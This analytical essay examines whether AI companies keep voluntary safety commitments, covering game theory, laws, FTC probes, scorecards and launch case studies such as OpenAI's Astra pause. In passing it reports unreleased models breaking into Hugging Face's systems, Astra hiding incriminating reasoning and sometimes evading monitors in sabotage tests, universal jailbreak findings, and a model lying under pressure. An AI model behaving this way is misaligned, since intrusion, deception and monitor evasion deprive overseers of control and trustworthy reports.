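| A releases early | A: +60, B: −150 | A: −80, B: −80 |

A does better by releasing early whatever B does. If B delays, A gains $60 million instead of losing $10 million, and if B releases early, A loses $80 million instead of $150 million. B faces the same choice, so both release early and each loses $80 million, although each would have lost only $10 million if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless.

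If an independent auditor raised the chance of being caught to 90%, the expected penalty would be about $181 million. A company that released early on its own would then lose $61 million, compared with $10 million if it waited. If its competitor had already released early, it would lose $201 million by doing the same and $150 million by waiting. Both companies would therefore keep their promise. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord could have this effect, but only if customers or officials learn what they find.

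An auditor may not be enough if customers judge companies against each other. When every company breaks the same promise, customers have no better-behaved company to move to, so each might lose $50 million from the damage to its reputation instead of $200 million. Even with the auditor in place, a company whose competitor had released early would lose about $66 million by also releasing early and $150 million by waiting, so it would release early. It would still wait if its competitor waited, so each company would keep the promise only if it expected the other to.

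Companies release new models repeatedly, which gives them another reason to cooperate. Suppose that, without an auditor, both companies delay until one of them breaks the promise, after which both always release early. The first company to break it gains an extra $70 million once, then loses $70 million in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. However, a company that thinks the next model could decide the whole race will care much less about later rounds. A company also cannot retaliate against a breach it never discovers.

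Unlike a voluntary promise, a government rule can block either of two competitors from releasing first, so neither has to trust the other to wait. Companies that want to slow down also have a legal reason to ask for such a rule, because a private agreement with competitors to hold back products might break competition law. The rule has to cover everyone who could take their customers, including developers abroad.

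### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Companies may also regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law. Suppose such a law would cost each of ten companies $500 million, and has a 40% chance of passing if they all ignore their promises and no chance if they all keep them. If all ten keep their promises, each saves $200 million on average, which is more than the $130 million cost of delay. But if each company's conduct changes the chance of a law by only four percentage points, keeping its own promise saves it only $20 million on average. Each company would therefore prefer to break its promise while the other nine keep theirs.

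Economists have studied this kind of bargain most closely in pollution control. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary deal while threatening to legislate. How much pollution the deal prevents depends partly on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power. In the AI example, a company that could secure a deal for the whole industry would pay up to $200 million to avoid a 40% chance of the law, but only $50 million to avoid a 10% chance. Voluntary rules should therefore weaken when legislation becomes less likely.

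The public can still benefit from this bargain. A voluntary rule that companies accept to avoid a law will probably be weaker than that law, but it can start sooner, and the law might never pass. The danger is that lawmakers stop pursuing the law because companies have promised to follow the rule, and the companies then stop following it once the threat is gone.

The threat of stricter regulation has been real in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A milder bill, SB 53, became law a year later. These events gave companies a reason to look responsible, but they do not show whether any company changed its conduct as a result.

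Officials can also apply pressure without a law. Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has praised the Trump administration for intervening "informally in the market" to insist that companies delay releases or do more testing. Such pressure can make a voluntary promise much riskier to break. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company delayed a model because of its promise or because the White House told it to.

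### The case for voluntary rules and the case against

The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows exactly what a good law would require. A company can replace a flawed test within weeks, while California needed more than a year after the veto to bring a narrower law into force. Developers also know more than legislators about how their models work and how people misuse them. If several companies try different tests and thresholds, lawmakers can later adopt the ones that worked.

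In June 2023, a Microsoft executive told Euronews (2023) that a voluntary code would probably become mandatory but that "it's good to get it right" first. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still sees promise in self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

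However, a trial run is only useful if someone records the results and acts on them. Companies can also use the flexibility to weaken their frameworks, as xAI and Google DeepMind did. Their expertise does not remove their conflict of interest, and it may be incomplete. For example, governments hold secret information about weapons that a developer would need to judge some of the worst risks.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a broader case against relying on voluntary commitments. He rates six ways of governing AI, including American regulation of medical devices and the EU AI Act, against six standards from political theory. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and "non-domination" (the ability of the people affected to challenge a decision). They fail on accountability, he finds, because outsiders cannot see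 what a company did and no body can make it explain itself or impose consequences. He also argues that competition tends to erode voluntary commitments, since a rival can spend less on safety.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. He also acknowledges that voluntary commitments may be weak because they are voluntary, not because the models they cover are powerful. His verdict on consequences seems too strong for companies covered by SB 53, which lets California penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. But the penalty is small, and California cannot use that law to block a release.

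By December 2026 Microsoft had decided that voluntary AI safety measures were no longer enough. Its president wrote in *AI safety can't wait* (Smith, 2026) that AI systems had defied instructions that year and that technology was moving faster than the ability to keep the public safe. Smith considers voluntary disclosure requirements insufficient, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). The company's white paper, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (Microsoft, 2026), calls for mandatory government testing before release at the "true frontier". Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt a release it considers too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*.

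Smith's diagnosis closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that the industry, in a race without rules, has created a system that "no one within it controls". A law would let a company slow down without losing customers to competitors that don't. Microsoft still wants governments to build their tests on the standards and practices that companies have already developed voluntarily.

Microsoft's support for a law may also reflect its commercial interests. A testing rule limited to the frontier would most burden the companies with the strongest models, and Microsoft may not always be one of them. It would also exempt open-weight models. Constantin explains this exemption as a way to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. The exemption would do little harm while open-weight models remain well behind the frontier, but if they caught up, the companies under the rule would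 again face competitors who did not have to wait.

Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models and also supports mandatory testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than Smith by calling for a compulsory waiting period before some deployments and outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. Giella reports that OpenAI supports independent testing and incident reporting but is more cautious about letting the government block a release. All three companies accept some binding rules and disagree mainly about how much power the government should have over a model that fails.

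### How a promise gains legal force

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company told customers that outsiders had tested its model for a danger when nobody had, the FTC could treat that as deception even though no law required the test.

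The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. An AI company's promise to pause at some future threshold would be harder to enforce this way, because the FTC would need to show that the promise misled consumers and that they cared about it.

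The FTC is investigating the safety of advanced AI. The investigation became public on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies advertised with what they did.

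On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic has warned the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law, but answering one is expensive, so an investigation can cost a company money even if it never leads to a fine. Anthropic also expected to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If companies believe that investigations depend more on politics than on conduct, they have less reason to keep their promises.

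State and European laws give safety frameworks more direct legal force:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026, with some provisions starting later | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
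| EU AI Act, supported by the Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to publish their reasons for any substantial change. They must report incidents that pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury within 24 hours, sooner than other incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains, which makes it riskier to hide a breach from the public. The state's annual incident reports, which begin in 2027, will help less. They will contain only anonymised, aggregated information,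 according to ZwillGen, so customers will not be able to use them to identify a careless company.

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show it in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The possible fines are also much larger than California's. Three per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would be $510 million, more than enough to make the company in the first example wait.

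Legal enforcement can also discourage companies from making clear promises. The FTC can act on a misleading claim, but not against a company that has made no claim about a test. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds and much of the wording. A lawyer who wants to avoid penalties therefore has good reason to replace "will" with "may". Vague wording protects a company less under the EU AI Act, because the Act's duties apply whatever the company has promised.

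## Scorecards of company conduct

A company has more reason to keep a safety promise if outsiders are likely to catch a breach. Scorecards are the most systematic attempt to catch breaches. The scorecard tied most closely to a set of promises covers the 2023 White House commitments.

### How researchers scored the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers used the original wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 judgements across the 16 companies.

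Four questions covered the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. To pass the first, a company had to name such a team publicly and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Twelve companies passed the question on safety research. Google passed all four questions, scoring 100% on this commitment, while OpenAI passed three (75%) and Anthropic two (50%). Each pass added one point to an overall score out of 30.

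The researchers used a lenient standard because the White House had not given them one. They gave a company credit for constructive steps even if its other actions contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

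The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, blog posts, research papers and policies, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the other 117. They attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

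### What the signatories had done

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
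| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% score for watermarks is misleading because that commitment covers only audio and images, and companies that don't make audio or image models passed automatically. Without the four watermark indicators, the average across the other 26 would be about 47%.

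The paper's text lists 11 companies, including Palantir, as scoring zero on the security of model weights, but its detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The average is the lowest of the eight either way. A zero does not mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected, since some signatories largely do not develop models and any company has good reason to keep quiet about its defences. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

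Public reporting is a better test of whether companies kept their commitments, because it is the only one that required them to publish anything. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) met the indicator for reporting safety evaluations. A company breaches the commitments if it does not report these evaluations for a model within their scope.

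The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The two comparisons largely overlap because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum by the time of the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early does not explain the higher scores. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because it was the main reason that companies passed an indicator on sharing information about risks.

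### Why the scores cannot show that signing mattered

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but its score doesn't show whether it would have met them without signing anything. Researchers would need a score from before July 2023 for comparison, and none exists.

Comparing early and late signatories does not solve the problem, because the more careful companies may have signed first. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

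As in SaferAI's audit, a company scores lower if it doesn't disclose what it does. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to provide any. A company could also raise its score by describing things it had always done. Even a true "yes" is weak evidence of safety. For example, a company passes on external red-teaming whether outside experts tested its models for two days or two months.

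### A better design

A before-and-after study could get closer to an answer. Researchers could use archived web pages to score the signatories as of June 2023, score them again as of December 2024, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. The estimated effect of signing would be:

(signatories' later score − their earlier score) − (non-signatories' later score − their earlier score)

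Suppose the signatories' score rose from 45% to 69% and the non-signatories' from 35% to 50%. The signatories gained 24 points, but the others gained 15 without signing, so the estimated effect of signing is nine points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which researchers could partly check by scoring both groups at two or three dates before July 2023. If the future signatories were already improving faster, the nine-point estimate would be too high.

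The researchers could also score practices that the commitments left out, such as watermarks for text. If signing mattered, a company should have improved more on the practices it promised than on the others. This comparison would help separate the effect of the promise from a general tendency to become more careful or disclose more. Scorers should not know which companies signed, as far as that is possible when the companies are so well known.

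Even this design has weaknesses. Non-signatories may copy signatories, which would hide a real effect. With 16 signatories, only a large effect would stand out from chance. Archived web pages show only what companies chose to publish, so measuring conduct itself would require inspecting confidential records. For future pledges, the White House study recommends the simpler step of having companies publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

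### Grades from a panel of experts

The White House study stops at the end of 2024 and leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index grades companies on how responsibly they behave, regardless of what they have promised, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

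The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included news reports, safety benchmark results and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

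| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
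| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some of the facts behind the grades are more useful than the grades because readers can judge them without an expert panel. For example, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) broke a promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and neither had published one by June 2026.

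The index also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being assessed. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left that period largely unexamined.

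Of the eight companies also graded in the December 2025 edition, four received a lower grade this time and only Meta received a higher one. Part of the change may come from the index itself, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. The panel also marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complained that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few closed companies decide what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator assesses whether a developer stops users from training away its safeguards, which is much harder when anyone can download the model. But open weights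 do not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. Alibaba also releases open-weight models, and it received a C- for current harms, while Mistral received an F.

The panel's views are a bigger problem for anyone using the grades as neutral measurements. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panel members such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share its concerns. In a comment the institute published, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel of optimists would surely have graded less harshly, above all on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66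 to roughly 2.9, about a B-, but the top three companies would stay in the same order. The panel's views therefore probably affect how low the grades are more than which company comes first. Outsiders cannot check this properly because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a much broader group. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report treats the effect of company safety frameworks as uncertain, which seems fairer than calling them a success or a failure, given how little developers disclose.

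### Whether scoring changes companies

The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put companies under "reputational pressure" to improve. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it. However, this is the organiser's own account. xAI declined to answer this year for the first time since the index began.

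The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence. In it, academics score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data and energy use to risks and safeguards. The average score in the first edition, in October 2023, was 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the academics asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Since they did so in reports written for the index, it is reasonable to credit the index with much of that disclosure. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can trace a change in AI companies' conduct to a particular scorecard, although publishing more does not by itself make a model safer.

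The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average of about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

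The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and added new companies. Stanford University (2025) advises reading the drop with the new criteria in mind. Some companies did disclose less. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer among the top three scorers, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

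Companies' willingness to answer may also depend on who asks. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich with eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) looks at three occasions when they could report their progress. When Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May, 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's own website in September. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked in December, 12 of the 27 replied.

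A senator is harder to ignore than a nonprofit because a senator can hold hearings and propose laws. The timing could also explain the difference, because the American election was over by December and companies may have lost interest.

Companies often gave little detail. Across the three occasions, they addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments. Google gave Warner details, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it and counted each company's best answer from the three occasions, so its ratings are probably generous. Even so, it rated many commitments as only partly met.

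The Brennan Center's method was better than the White House study's in one respect. If a commitment made no sense for a company, the Brennan Center marked it "not applicable" instead of awarding a pass. For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

### Where the scorecards agree and clash

Three scorecards rate AI developers in general, and they overlap enough to compare several companies. The transparency scores fall into three groups, with averages of 78, 36 and 15.

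| Company | White House commitments (to December 2024) | AI Safety Index (to June 2026) | Transparency index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | Middle group |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Middle group |
| Google | 77% | C | Middle group |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | Middle group |
| IBM | 53% | Not graded | 95 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | F | 14 |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | F | Bottom group |

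Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta on both the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index, although the two assessments differed in evidence, graders and year. xAI and Mistral score poorly wherever they are graded. Differences of that size between companies are probably real.

IBM's scores conflict most clearly. It leads the transparency index by a wide margin but scored only 53% on the White House commitments, with zeros for red-teaming and for the security of model weights. A third of the index's points are for disclosing what went into a model, such as data, labour and energy. IBM sells to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than the rest. OpenAI, by contrast, came first on the White House commitments, but of the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, only Meta scored lower in 2025.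 A customer who wants to know where a model's data came from would therefore need a different scorecard from an official who wants to know whether anyone tested the model for weapons risks.

The scorecards also share people and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study borrowed its approach from the index. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. That comparison has the same flaw as the one between early and late White House signatories.

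The absolute scores are much less reliable than the rankings. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks, but its own panel assigned the grades. SaferAI had given Anthropic's framework 34%, but the panel gave Anthropic a B-, even though the company had by then removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

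## Cases in which a commitment met a product launch

A scorecard can show that a company has a safeguard, but not whether the company would have launched its product without one. Individual launches are better evidence of that. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have each had to weigh a published promise against a model they wanted to release.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

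Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic promised stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind.

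In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not tell for certain when its models had crossed a threshold. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had developed classifiers to filter content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Companies like to praise their own policies, but Anthropic also admits the policy's failures in the same post, which makes the claim more believable. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic might have built its filters anyway, since some other companies introduced similar ones. Checking whether Anthropic kept its promise would also require comparing the standards before and after 14 May 2025, when it issued a new version of the policy.

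The promise was also fairly easy to keep. Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable", so this case is little evidence of what the company would do if a safeguard might delay a model for months.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it had safeguards against misuse, and to protect the model from theft during development.

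In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The first system it released at that level was ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave it a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags conversations on the relevant topic and a second model checks whether an answer is safe to show.

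OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites this as a case in which the framework guided the company. The timing supports that account, since OpenAI introduced the safeguards when its commitment required them. But OpenAI did not describe delaying or cancelling any launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commitment changed what the company did.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

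The clearest sign of a promise affecting development came in August 2026. OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

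On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would also slow Astra's development, as the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to deploy. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

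OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning. Its announcements do not give an earlier planned release date, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the delay.

On a strict reading, OpenAI promised to halt development but only slowed it, since smaller training runs continued. OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. The promise's wording allows this defence, but it also means that OpenAI decided when the promise took effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the safeguards must stop malicious users and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself, but does not specify how well they must do either.

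It is also hard to attribute the whole pause to the promise. In July, other unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused for two weeks after that incident to harden its training systems. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI named the framework as its reason for them. They also burdened OpenAI, which estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

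Some of the work probably made the model safer. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in most of OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. But the model OpenAI released was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

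### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" clause

Six months earlier, OpenAI had relied on a disputed reading of the same framework. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. Misalignment here means acting against the developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

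On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. Its monitoring of internal use was weaker, because it reviewed activity afterwards and so could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, a document it uses to justify its safeguards.

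The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also rejected OpenAI's explanation that the wording was ambiguous, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

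OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. In its main table, the risk column describes how a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column has no such condition. A second table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is High or Critical in any category, which fits the idea that a model needs both abilities to trigger the rule.

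The more natural reading still favours the critics, because the requirement itself contains no exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. That supports the critics, though "probably" suggests the clause was not perfectly clear even to a careful reader.

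OpenAI's claim about the model is harder to defend than its reading of the text. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the system card, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and US government testers saw it find new results after tens of hours of work. But the model failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of longer and more complicated attacks.

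OpenAI assumed its model had a dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule one out, but it assumed the model lacked a dangerous ability to act autonomously because its substitute tests had not found one. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the extra safeguards. It published its explanation with the release, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand.

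Even the safeguards that OpenAI did add against misuse had serious gaps. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitor attached to earlier models and found six complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many different harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find one that worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI judged that the remaining risk was low enough because jailbreaks took effort to find and it could still catch and ban the people using them.

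### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The main source for the Google case is the Midas Project's account. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a promise in Google's framework to re-evaluate a model whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. According to the Midas Project, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had also run new safety tests and that the results supported the launch.

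Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which would make Google's first answer misleading. The timing supports this suspicion but does not prove it, because a company can also raise a model's score on puzzles by giving it more computing time to answer, without training a new one.

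The score nearly tripled, which is almost certainly a material increase in performance, so the promise probably applied. However, the wording Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If Google's second answer was true, it may have kept its promise, and the real problem is that outsiders can't check.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a number that outsiders could check. As Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

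One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test, according to the Midas Project. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a coding agent, which can act on a computer, than in a chatbot.

xAI broke its promise unless the framework exempted coding models, and Gallagher mentions no such exemption. An exemption might have been reasonable, since a test built around conversations may predict little about a model that mostly writes software. But xAI had published the framework only a week earlier and could have included one. Of the disputed cases, this one looks most like a plain breach, provided the Midas Project has reported the score and the limit correctly.

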